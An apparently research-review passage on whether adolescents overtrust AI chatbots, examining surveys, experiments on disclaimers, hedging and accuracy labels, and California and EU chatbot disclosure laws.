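Some findings cited as evidence of trust are about comfort. In October 2026, the Knight Foundation published surveys of high school students and young adults. Its *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) reports that they feel most free to express themselves in private settings, such as at home and, increasingly, with AI chatbots. The page doesn't report that they believe what chatbots tell them.

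The same day, the blogger Werdmuller (2026) linked to this page in a post titled *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives*. The body of the post reports that 48% of high-school-age chatbot users felt more free to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. The line under the headline changes this to 48% of "young people who use AI", who "trust it more than the humans in their lives", which treats feeling free to speak as trust and extends a finding about high school students to young people in general.

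The post is mostly about privacy, and "trust" is a natural word for being willing to confide in someone. A reader who sees only the headline is likely to think that half of young people would believe a chatbot over their mother. But a girl could tell a chatbot a secret she would never tell her mother and still ask her mother whether a rash needs a doctor.

Comfort still matters for overtrust because it affects which questions adolescents bring to a chatbot and whom else they ask. Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety organisation, found that 35% of children who used chatbots, and 50% of vulnerable children who did, said it felt like talking to a friend. One in eight users said they talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. These children may not believe chatbots more readily than others do, but they have nobody to tell them when a chatbot is wrong.

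### Saying that one checks, and checking

Google's survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers seems to show that most are careful. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, 77% claimed to ask themselves always or often whether online information is trustworthy. (Rojas' article is from November 2026, but Google's *The Future Report* (2026), which appears to be the same survey, came out in June.)

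Google's *Guiding the AI generation*, a guest post by an outside expert, gives a fuller version of the question, which was about information found "when using the internet or AI for learning". A boy who is suspicious of unfamiliar websites could therefore answer "always" even if he has never doubted a chatbot. The post reports that a third of 13- to 15-year-olds and 52% of 16- to 18-year-olds chose "always". It describes the younger group as "considering" whether information is trustworthy and the older group as "verifying" it, which are very different activities. A student who considers whether the railway date is right may decide within a second that it looks fine, while verifying it means opening another source.

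An earlier survey, Google's *What 7,000 teens in Europe told us about the future of technology*, found that 55% of teenagers said they consider whether content is trustworthy and 46% said they check it against other sources. Both figures are self-reported, and self-reports can greatly overstate what people do. Hargittai and colleagues observed students in Chicago who said they checked authors fairly often, but none verified an author while being observed.

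In *Investigating Middle School Students Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT for Science Investigation* (2025), Abdelghani and colleagues asked 63 students aged 14 and 15 to solve science problems with ChatGPT's help. Many asked questions that were unclear or didn't fit the task, and had trouble judging how good the answers were or noticing when they needed to ask again. Although they could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, their explanations of the science were often vague, incomplete or wrong.

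Students who said they understood ChatGPT well and used it a lot tended to be worse at choosing questions and judging answers. Those with better metacognitive skills, the ability to monitor their own thinking, tended to do better. A teenager's claim to understand chatbots may therefore be a warning sign, though a correlation among 63 students is modest evidence.

Students can do poorly on these tasks for reasons other than overtrust. For example, a student might ask a muddled question, get a correct answer to it and copy that answer into her work. The answer she believed was true, but she misjudged what she needed to know. Researchers would need the measures of discrimination described earlier to distinguish this mistake from overtrust.

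Solyst and colleagues give more direct evidence of overtrust in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024). They ran a small workshop on ChatGPT with middle-school girls, who at first trusted it too much. After the researchers deliberately showed them its mistakes, the girls became disillusioned with what it could do, though they stayed hopeful about future versions. Their disillusionment doesn't mean they got better at judging answers, and it could lead them to reject good ones. Today's chatbots also make fewer mistakes than the one in the workshop.

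### How trust in machines changes with age

Children start to prefer accurate sources long before adolescence, as Koenig, Harris and colleagues found with three- and four-year-olds. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar research on machines, including Geng and colleagues' conclusion that even very young children prefer reliable computers to unreliable ones.

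This ability probably helps a teenager with a chatbot less than one might hope. A three-year-old can tell that an adult who calls a cup a shoe is unreliable, because she already knows what a cup is. Experiments show that young children use evidence of errors when they have it. The girl with the railway essay doesn't know when the railway came, so she can't recognize a wrong date as evidence that the chatbot is unreliable.

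Findings on older children seem mixed. Ozturk and colleagues report that Hoehl and colleagues found older children less swayed than younger ones by a machine's human-like features but more likely to trust its information. Flanagan and colleagues found that school-age children are more sceptical than adults of robots that make mistakes, and grow more sceptical with age.

Both findings could be right if older children begin with more trust in what a machine tells them but lose it faster once they see the machine fail. A pupil using a chatbot can't detect many of its errors, so she would usually keep her initial trust, but might lose too much of it after one obvious mistake. The girls in Solyst and colleagues' workshop behaved somewhat like this. But the explanation is a guess, and it rests partly on experiments with robots, whose mistakes may be much easier to notice than a wrong date from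 a chatbot.

Andries and Robertson found that children aged 6 to 11 overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants. That result is hard to apply to a 15-year-old using a current chatbot, because she is older and the chatbot can do far more than a smart speaker could in 2023. The same high opinion of the chatbot would be closer to the truth.

Two features of adolescence seem more relevant than these experiments. The first is that pupils mostly ask about things they are still learning. An adult who asks a chatbot about her own job can often tell when the answer is wrong, while a pupil doing homework on the causes of a war has little to compare the answer with. Knowing more should help, and some of the students Ozturk and colleagues interviewed said so. But the students in Abdelghani and colleagues' experiment did poorly even on topics they said they knew well. They may have overestimated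 their knowledge or not thought to use it.

Adolescents also care a lot about how others see them. A pupil who asks a question in class risks looking stupid, and asking a chatbot avoids that risk. Werdmuller attributes the Knight Foundation's result partly to a fear of being judged. This explains why a teenager would ask a chatbot, but it doesn't show that she believes the answer because the chatbot was kind. Researchers can test that by varying the chatbot's style. Her classmates may influence her beliefs more directly, for example by telling her that a certain chatbot is never wrong about maths.

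### When young people build their own chatbots

Ozturk and colleagues studied what young people mean by "trustworthy" by having 115 students build chatbots on a platform called LUMI. Students wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for a chatbot, then tested it. They also set four sliders to low, medium or high to control how it expressed itself. At high *confidence* it stated answers flatly, and at low confidence it hedged. At high *transparency* it gave its sources, limits and uncertainties without being asked. The table gives the average final settings, where 1 is low and 3 is high.

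| Age | Students | Chatbots | Confidence | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 76 | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| 10 to 13 | 24 | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| 14 to 18 | 15 | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Compared with students aged 14 to 18, those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident and disclose less about their limits. In interviews, the younger students tended to call a chatbot trustworthy if it fulfilled its purpose, while the older students put more weight on whether it was transparent and disclosed gaps in its knowledge.

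Some of the younger students extended the idea of purpose to chatbots that were meant to be wrong. They built 34 chatbots for hobbies and entertainment, and set up ten of these to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student, who had made a chatbot to mislead people and another to answer science questions, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well".

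This is a reasonable use of "trustworthy". People call an alarm clock trustworthy because it rings when they set it to, and the student knew that the answers were false. The idea becomes risky when he uses a chatbot that somebody else built. If he thinks its purpose is to answer questions, and it always produces an answer, it will seem to work as intended. He would need a separate test for whether the answers are true.

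Students can give a chatbot a high confidence setting while knowing that sounding sure is different from being right. One student in the younger group set a deliberately wrong chatbot's confidence to high because "it's gotta be pretty confident and know that they're right, even if they're not". The same student set a schoolwork chatbot's confidence to medium so that users could correct it, which shows a good understanding of how tone can mislead.

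The joke chatbots don't fully explain the age difference either. Among chatbots for schoolwork, the average confidence setting was 2.69 in the younger group and 2.13 in the older one. But the 58 chatbots in the table came from only 24 students, and the older group had just 15 students. The younger group also attended a two-day summer camp and gave interviews in groups of two or three, while the older group took a weekly online course and gave interviews alone. Ozturk and colleagues therefore say they can't attribute the differences to age.

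The evidence on the youngest children is even less informative, because the researchers did not interview them and relied on their settings and their teachers' observations. One teacher described a pupil who said the class couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a shared story, because the character had eaten everyone's picnic. This pupil was judging whether the character was nice, and there is little reason to expect a 15-year-old to judge a homework chatbot the same way.

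The platform may also have taught students a false theory, that clear enough instructions stop a chatbot from making errors. To make sure that students met some errors, the researchers had another model grade each chatbot's instructions. If the instructions scored low on clarity, specificity or coherence, the system secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. The rewriting stopped when a student improved the instructions enough. One student in the younger group added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may well have helped, but partly because the system was designed to stop adding errors when the instructions became clearer.

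A student who leaves the workshop thinking that good instructions prevent hallucinations in ordinary chatbots has the same mistaken theory as the Copilot users who blamed their prompts for bad answers. The survey that measured learning could not have detected this mistake, because students got credit for disagreeing that "there is no way to control hallucinations". Scores for awareness of hallucinations rose in both age groups.

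### Who trusts chatbots more

In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between individual teenagers. They surveyed 153 middle-school students in China, where middle school can cover ages from about 12 to 18, and also interviewed some students. The questionnaires measured trust in chatbots, knowledge of AI, social anxiety, sense of identity and psychological resilience (the ability to cope with and recover from difficulties).

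Students with more resilience trusted chatbots more, which complicates the common picture of troubled teenagers as the ones who trust AI. The finding fits how these students used chatbots, mostly to find information and polish their writing for school and exams. Qiu and colleagues did not see the strong emotional trust that some media reports describe. Students who cope well may just be more willing to depend on a useful tool. The relationship between social anxiety and trust depended on the student's age.

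The trust questionnaire had 12 items, including whether chatbots act in the student's best interest and whether she could depend on them completely. It did not test whether chatbots answered her questions correctly, so a higher trust score could have reflected more overtrust or better judgement. The study also concludes that teenagers tend to overestimate their knowledge of AI. Its AI knowledge questionnaire asked students to rate themselves on statements such as "I believe I can master the knowledge and skills related to AI", so a high score may partly reflect confidence.

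### Where the risk is greatest

Overtrust does most harm when a chatbot is often wrong about something, the user can't tell, and the mistake matters. School research on obscure topics meets at least the first two conditions. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* found that the AI answers in Google's search engine changed substantially from one search to the next for more than four in ten history questions. More than a quarter of the AI's citations were to forums and social media posts.

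In *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*, McNeal (2026) quotes Google's reply that the queries were ambiguous and contrived. Ambiguous questions do invite different answers, and more than one can be right. But a pupil usually searches once, so she can't tell that another try would have given a different answer.

Pupils are probably less at risk of believing wrong answers in maths homework, since current chatbots are very good at it and a pupil can often check a solution by putting it back into the equation. The risk is harder to judge for advice. A 15-year-old who was scared of failing a chemistry test told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" The chatbot couldn't predict his result, but the reassurance presumably did him little harm. The same trust would be dangerous if he asked how many tablets are safe to take.

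The best-supported warning sign of overtrust in adolescents is probably a high opinion of their own understanding of chatbots, which was associated with worse judgement in Abdelghani and colleagues' experiment. Pupils who know little about the subject, or have nobody else to ask, are also less likely to find out that an answer is wrong. Children aged 10 to 13 may plausibly be at more risk than older teenagers, but the evidence is a handful of students at a summer camp and the teenagers' own claims in Google's survey.

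Evidence about which theories adolescents hold is thinner. The Searchlight survey asked only adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question, so it can't show how many 14-year-olds think the chatbot looks the answer up. That theory seems the most dangerous for school research, because it makes an invented book title look like proof. The idea that a good prompt prevents errors could be nearly as bad, since a pupil who is proud of her prompt has a reason not to check the answer. Thinking of the chatbot as a friend is more likely to matter when adolescents ask it for advice.

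It is also unclear whether adolescents overtrust chatbots more than adults do. Pew found that the two groups have broadly similar opinions about whether AI can match people, and Flanagan and colleagues' comparison was about robots. None of the studies above gave adolescents and adults the same chatbot answers and counted how many right and wrong ones each group accepted. Even if adolescents did as well as adults, they could still overtrust chatbots, because adults who read Theta's answers in Chen and colleagues' experiment agreed with it at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

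A fair comparison of adolescents and adults must allow for what each group already knows. If a 40-year-old rejects a false claim about the Cold War that a 14-year-old accepts, he may just remember more history and be equally trusting on other subjects. Researchers could include questions that neither is likely to be able to answer from memory, such as when the railway reached a small town in another country, and give both the same time and access to other sources. If the girl still accepted more of the chatbot's wrong dates than he did, her age would be a much better explanation than her ignorance of history.

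## Choosing what to disclose about the system

ChatGPT always displays a warning that it can make mistakes. The girl with the railway essay has probably seen it hundreds of times, and she copied the date anyway. The warning is a *disclosure*, a notice or explanation about the system that accompanies its answers regardless of their content. A company can easily add a disclosure without changing the model. But each disclosure corrects only certain false beliefs, and a person with a different false belief may ignore it or even find it reassuring.

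| Disclosure | False belief it could correct | What the user must understand | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | A person is writing the replies | Nobody is reading or answering | Go to a person for things only people can do |
| "It can make mistakes" | The answers are always right | This answer may be one of the mistakes | Decide which answers to check, and check them |
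| An explanation of how it produces answers | It looks everything up | An exact date or title may have no source behind it | Look for the source |
| Reliability figures for a kind of question | It is equally good at everything | This question belongs to a kind it often gets wrong | Check these answers and accept most of the others |

The user must also notice the disclosure. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the research on what happens next. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and relying on it. The girl might doubt the date but be in too much of a hurry to check it, or she might check it by asking the same chatbot again. If half of all users noticed a warning, half of those doubted the answer, half of those checked it and half of the checks worked, the warning would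 help users catch about 6% of errors. Nearly all the studies in the review measure reliance and few measure the earlier steps, so it is often hard to tell at which step a warning failed.

### "This is an AI"

This notice corrects the belief that a human is at the other end. Few people in the Searchlight survey believed this of AI systems in general, but more might believe it of a chatbot with a human name and voice. Companies can't rely on the chatbot to tell users that it is AI, so a fixed label in the app would be safer. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that current systems often disclose this, but fail to in some common uses. Disclosure also varied between providers and was easy to suppress with instructions.

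The label doesn't help the schoolgirl, who already knows that she is talking to a machine, and it may make things worse for someone who trusts machines because they are machines. Such a person, like the CNTI interviewee who thought chatbots couldn't be biased, reasons that a chatbot is a machine, so it is neutral, so it can be believed. The label confirms that the chatbot is a machine but doesn't correct the mistaken belief that this makes it neutral.

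People don't seem to trust an adviser less because it is an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. In one experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers, who were other participants, 65% of the time. The AI may have argued better, so the difference can't be attributed to the label alone. A clean test would give everyone the same messages and change only who they were said to come from.

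Disclosing AI use can also raise trust by making the sender look honest. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew about the AI's involvement. Many favoured disclosure on principle and may have taken it as a sign of integrity. When the experts were unsure who had written a summary, they looked for robotic phrasing instead of judging the science. Earlier studies often found that disclosing AI use lowers trust, so the effect of disclosure probably depends on what readers already think of AI and of people who admit to using it.

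### "It can make mistakes"

The most informative test of a standing disclaimer compares it with two more elaborate alternatives. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 American adults, with an average age of 43.5. Each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice was bad. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the advice in one of four forms:

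- plain advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation;
- the same advice followed by a disclaimer, which asked people to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full context;
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted, in pink or red depending on how low a probability the model had given them;
- an *implicit answer*, which argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

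The table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance. People who saw them also followed correct advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.70, so the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad and not just made them warier.

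None of the three helped in this way with the jars. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. Those who saw plain advice followed it 80% of the time when it was better than their own estimate and 61% of the time when it wasn't. With the disclaimer, the figures were 74% and 53%. With the implicit answer, both were 45%, so people ignored much of the good advice along with the bad, perhaps because they didn't want to do the last calculation themselves.

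Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures can reduce overreliance but generally don't produce appropriate reliance. The disclaimer's success on the LSAT is an exception, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The result had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of 36 comparisons with plain advice, of which one or two would look significant by chance alone. It came from only two questions, and people's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

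On the LSAT questions in the experiment, people gained more confidence after seeing the advice when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow it than when they made the right one. Among people who followed the advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good.

A disclaimer seemed to help a little in a university classroom. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for a hard database question, and 199 completed the assignment. The tutor often misled them. Revising their answers with its help lowered their scores by an average of 0.1 out of 1, while their confidence rose. Scores fell by 0.05 among students whose tutor ended its replies with a disclaimer and by 0.14 among the rest, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

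ChatGPT's own warning had no visible effect in a trial with 186 Turkish medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had the students diagnose ambiguous cases and then showed them an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. Students changed their answer in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They followed the advice so rarely that the warning could hardly have lowered their trust further. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because a result from students who were already sceptical is weak evidence about pupils who believe everything they read.

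The best evidence on younger pupils comes from *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026), which studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils were practising algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read his guidance carefully. Maddox in fact followed fixed rules and made no mistakes.

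The pupils who saw the warning asked Maddox for more hints, about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made errors about as often as the others. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made them more reflective. It may also have made them less sure of themselves. Either way, they responded to doubts about Maddox by asking Maddox for more hints. This did no harm because Maddox was always right, but a pupil who did the same with a chatbot could collect three more wrong statements about the railway and feel that she had checked its answer.

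### Warnings that wear off or reassure

People stop noticing warnings that keep turning out to be irrelevant, a process called *habituation*. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and shows the same warning under every answer. A pupil who checks each answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and will reasonably conclude that the warning isn't worth her time. The better the chatbot gets, the faster she will learn to ignore the warning, even when it appears under an invented book title. Each participant in the experiment with the LSAT and the jars saw only four pieces of advice, so the disclaimer's effect had little time to wear off. The researchers doubt that the effect would last, and suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially likely.

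A warning can also make a chatbot seem honest. If a stranger says, "I think it's three blocks, but I don't live here," his admission is useful because he would have left it out if he had been sure. A standing notice appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so it gives no information about any one answer. But a user who thinks of the chatbot as a person may take the notice to be as frank as the stranger's admission, and may even assume the chatbot would have told her if it had been unsure about the railway.

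Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers, in the words of its subtitle, "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". In the study, 52 people read short paragraphs categorized as finance, medicine or AI-generated information. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

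The results don't support the subtitle. Participants made no decisions, and Todkar didn't compare their confidence with the paragraphs' accuracy, so the study could not detect overconfidence. Average trust was fairly high, at 3.94, but Todkar doesn't report whether it was higher with a disclaimer than without one, the comparison needed to support the claim. Trust was slightly lower for the AI paragraphs than for the medical ones.

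The measure of influence is doubtful too. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12, only slightly below the 3.40 for a bold disclaimer, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant. The gap of 0.01 between the banner (3.11) and no disclaimer (3.12) among the AI paragraphs is not evidence that people overlook banners, although Todkar presents it that way.

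The case for the "trap" therefore rests on participants' written comments. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. So at least one person read a warning as a sign of honesty. That is a good reason to test the idea properly, but it doesn't show that the reaction is common or that it leads people to accept more wrong answers.

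### Explaining how the chatbot produces answers

Unlike a general warning, an explanation of how a chatbot works can show users what kind of mistake to expect. Someone who learns that a chatbot without search generates book titles from patterns has a reason to doubt a title it gives her. If she is told only that it can make mistakes, she has no such reason, and she may think of mistakes as typing errors or out-of-date pages.

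A fixed explanation would often be false, though. "This chatbot does not look things up" is wrong whenever the chatbot runs a search, and a pupil who has just watched it search will learn to ignore the notice. It would be better to report what happened each time, for instance with the line "No web search for this answer". This still counts as a disclosure, because it depends on what the system did and not on what the answer says. To benefit from it, the girl must also realise that a book the chatbot names without searching may not exist.

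There is little evidence that explanations improve people's decisions. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work made viewers more alert to contradictions but left their overall agreement with the chatbot about the same. In the database class, some students saw the tutor's *system prompt*, the instructions its developers had given it, and others saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions. Neither reduced the harm from bad advice, though students who saw the full prompt gained less unwarranted confidence than those who read an unrelated text. The prompt and summary groups both began with higher expectations of how helpful the tutor would be and were more disappointed afterwards.

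But those texts described the tutor's purpose, not how it produced sentences, so they were a poor test of whether an explanation can correct the look-up theory. They do show that openness about a system can work as advertising. An explanation can also push trust too low if a pupil takes "predicts the next word" to mean "just autocomplete".

### Publishing how often it is right

Reliability figures address the belief that a chatbot is equally good at everything. The invented pupil's chatbot is right 99% of the time on standard school facts and 60% of the time on local history. If she asks 900 questions about school facts and 100 about local history, she will get about 9 wrong answers on school facts and 40 on local history. A standing warning would appear 1,000 times for 49 errors, while a label shown only on local history would appear 100 times and cover 40 of them. She would have a good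 reason to follow the label, because two in five of her checks would find an error, and she could go on believing most of what the chatbot told her about photosynthesis.

Students in the database class asked for information like this. When the researchers asked what else they wanted to know about the tutor, the students mentioned statistics on its accuracy, a confidence percentage for each answer, and whether other people had found mistakes. (Confidence in a single answer belongs in the model's wording of that answer.) Some wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility, not theirs.

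People can use information about accuracy when they get it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, some AI advisers were always right and others always wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation trusted the good advisers far more than the bad ones (67% compared with 21%). Without this feedback, the bad advisers persuaded participants 48% of the time and the good ones 38%, so talking to an adviser evidently wasn't enough to judge its accuracy. A published accuracy figure could partly replace the feedback most users never receive, although reading that a chatbot is often wrong about dates is less memorable than discovering that it has just misled you.

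Some direct evidence also supports describing where a system fails. In one study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately in three areas. By contrast, Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they reviewed. They call descriptions of failures promising but note that the evidence is limited.

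Measuring a chatbot's accuracy by topic is difficult in practice. Somebody has to decide whether a question about a town's railway counts as history, local history or transport, and the accuracy figure may be different for each. The figure will also go out of date when the company changes the model or turns on search. If the company that sells the chatbot also measures its accuracy, it has an incentive to choose easy questions. A rough label from an independent tester, such as "often wrong about local dates", might be more useful to a teenager than a percentage to one decimal place.

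### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have laws on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers "companion chatbots", which the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes as systems that give human-like responses and can interact socially with users, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was the first law on companion chatbots with protections designed for minors, and it lets people who have suffered harm sue.

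Under the general duty in the California Legislature's *California § 22602* (2025), an operator must give clear and conspicuous notice that its chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. It also lists the systems the law excludes, including game characters that can only discuss the game and chatbots that only handle customer service.

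Operators have further duties to users they know are minors. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, operators must tell these users that they are interacting with AI. In a continuing conversation, operators must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. A 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth might get neither notice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has considered a bill that would change the threshold for these duties. In September 2026, California also enacted other laws on children and chatbots, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

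Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. The second duty matters once an answer leaves the chat. If the girl's paragraph about the railway carried a mark that survived copying, her teacher could find out where it came from.

All these notices address one false belief, that a person is talking or made the content. (California's reminder to take a break is about time spent and doesn't correct a belief.) They don't correct the look-up theory, the belief that the chatbot is a neutral machine or the belief that it is an all-round expert. A label that identifies text as AI-written doesn't show whether the text is true. A pupil who asks when the railway came and closes the app after two minutes won't see the three-hour reminder, even if the law covers her chatbot.

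Companies can't escape responsibility for wrong answers just by disclosing that errors are possible. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Unlike a notice, this kind of liability gives the company a reason to make the answers right.

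### Reminding people in distress

A reminder that a chatbot is not human could hurt some of the people lawmakers want it to protect. For example, a 15-year-old might tell a chatbot that she thinks about harming herself because a machine wouldn't be shocked or tell her parents. She already knows it isn't human, so the reminder wouldn't correct a false belief. If it appears just after she confides, it may feel like a rejection or proof that nobody is listening. Like some of the children in Internet Matters' survey, she may have no one else to talk to. She might close the app before she sees the number of a crisis line.

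But a person can know something at the start of a conversation and lose sight of it three hours later. April, in the study of emotional support, slipped into talking about what AI "wants". A distressed teenager may similarly come to count on a chatbot for things it can't do, such as noticing that she has gone quiet and coming to find her. SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, so the reminder should not be the only thing she sees.

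The reply is a good defence of telling her that she is talking to an AI, but a weaker defence of doing so at fixed intervals, because a timer goes off regardless of what she has just written. A better reminder would come at a pause and connect the fact to something she can do, for instance "I'm an AI, so I can't come and help you, but someone on this line can talk to you now". Researchers could test whether this works better by comparing how many users contact a person and how many leave after each wording.

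### A notice for a 13-year-old

For a pupil who asks about her town's history, a useful notice might read:

> **This chatbot didn't search the web for this answer.** Chatbots can make up exact dates and book titles, especially about local history. It's best to find a date or title on another website or in a book before you copy it.

The warning names the kind of error to look for, so the user knows which part of the answer to doubt. It directs her to another source because the pupils in Tokyo responded to a vaguer warning by asking the same tutor again. It should appear only when the chatbot has answered a question of this kind without searching, so that users get used to it more slowly. It doesn't mention Einstein's birthday, which she has little reason to doubt.

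The case for this notice is mostly an inference from other studies. The experiment in Tokyo used a general warning about a maths tutor that made no errors, and it didn't give pupils another source to consult. The notice needs a trial with 13-year-olds who see right and wrong answers, some with this notice, some with "It can make mistakes" and some with neither. The trial should record whether they open another source, and how many correct dates they reject along with the invented ones. It should last at least a few weeks, because pupils who heed the notice at first may stop noticing it by the end of term. Even if the notice works in the trial, it can only help if the software recognises "when did the trains come here" as a question about local history.

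## Choosing how the model should answer

A chatbot can also express doubt within the answer, next to an uncertain detail such as a date. Developers can train or instruct a model to do this, and to cite sources, explain its answers, expose contradictions, ask questions before answering, or sound less like a friend. These *model behaviours* could all help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but several can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

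### Expressing doubt

If the model answers "I'm not sure, but I think the railway arrived in 1871", the schoolgirl has a reason to look elsewhere that she wouldn't get from "The railway arrived in 1871". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% when it began "I am sure it's".

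In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressions of doubt also lead to better decisions. They gave 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers that expressed no doubt, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

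| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only doubt expressed in the first person made a statistically reliable difference compared with answers that expressed no doubt. Further analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that it helped because people followed fewer wrong answers.

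But the researchers had added the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have shown anyone which answers were wrong. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people answered correctly 75.7% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 73.6% of the time when it wasn't. The hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, which is a good idea when half of its answers are wrong but a much worse one when a chatbot is right 95% of the time.

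The people without AI did at least as well as any other group, and nearly all of them searched the web. Expressing doubt in the first person therefore mostly undid the harm caused by the AI's bad advice. It also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without doubt). One participant called the AI "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a reason to make it express doubt this way only rarely, even when the doubt is warranted.

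### Why a hedge has to track the chance of error

A hedge is useful if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong.

| How the chatbot hedges | Answers hedged | Errors among them | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 100 | 20 | 20% | (none unhedged) |
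| At random | 40 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Mostly on its errors | 24 | 16 | 67% | 5% |

If the hedges were placed at random, a pupil who checked only the hedged answers would make 40 checks and catch 8 errors. If the hedges fell mostly on wrong answers, she would make 24 checks and catch 16. She could also trust the unhedged answers more than before, so better hedging can reduce both overtrust and undertrust. If every answer were hedged, she would have to check all 100 or, more likely, would stop noticing the hedges.

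Models contain information about their own errors that their answers often don't convey. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The internal probabilities of three older models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the confidence of people who had read the models' explanations scored only about 0.6.

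To see whether wording could close this gap, Steyvers and colleagues had models write answers worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the models' internal probabilities. The researchers then selected the answers whose wording matched the model's confidence. For these answers, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers simulated this match by selecting answers afterwards, the approach still needs a trial with a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence as it answers.

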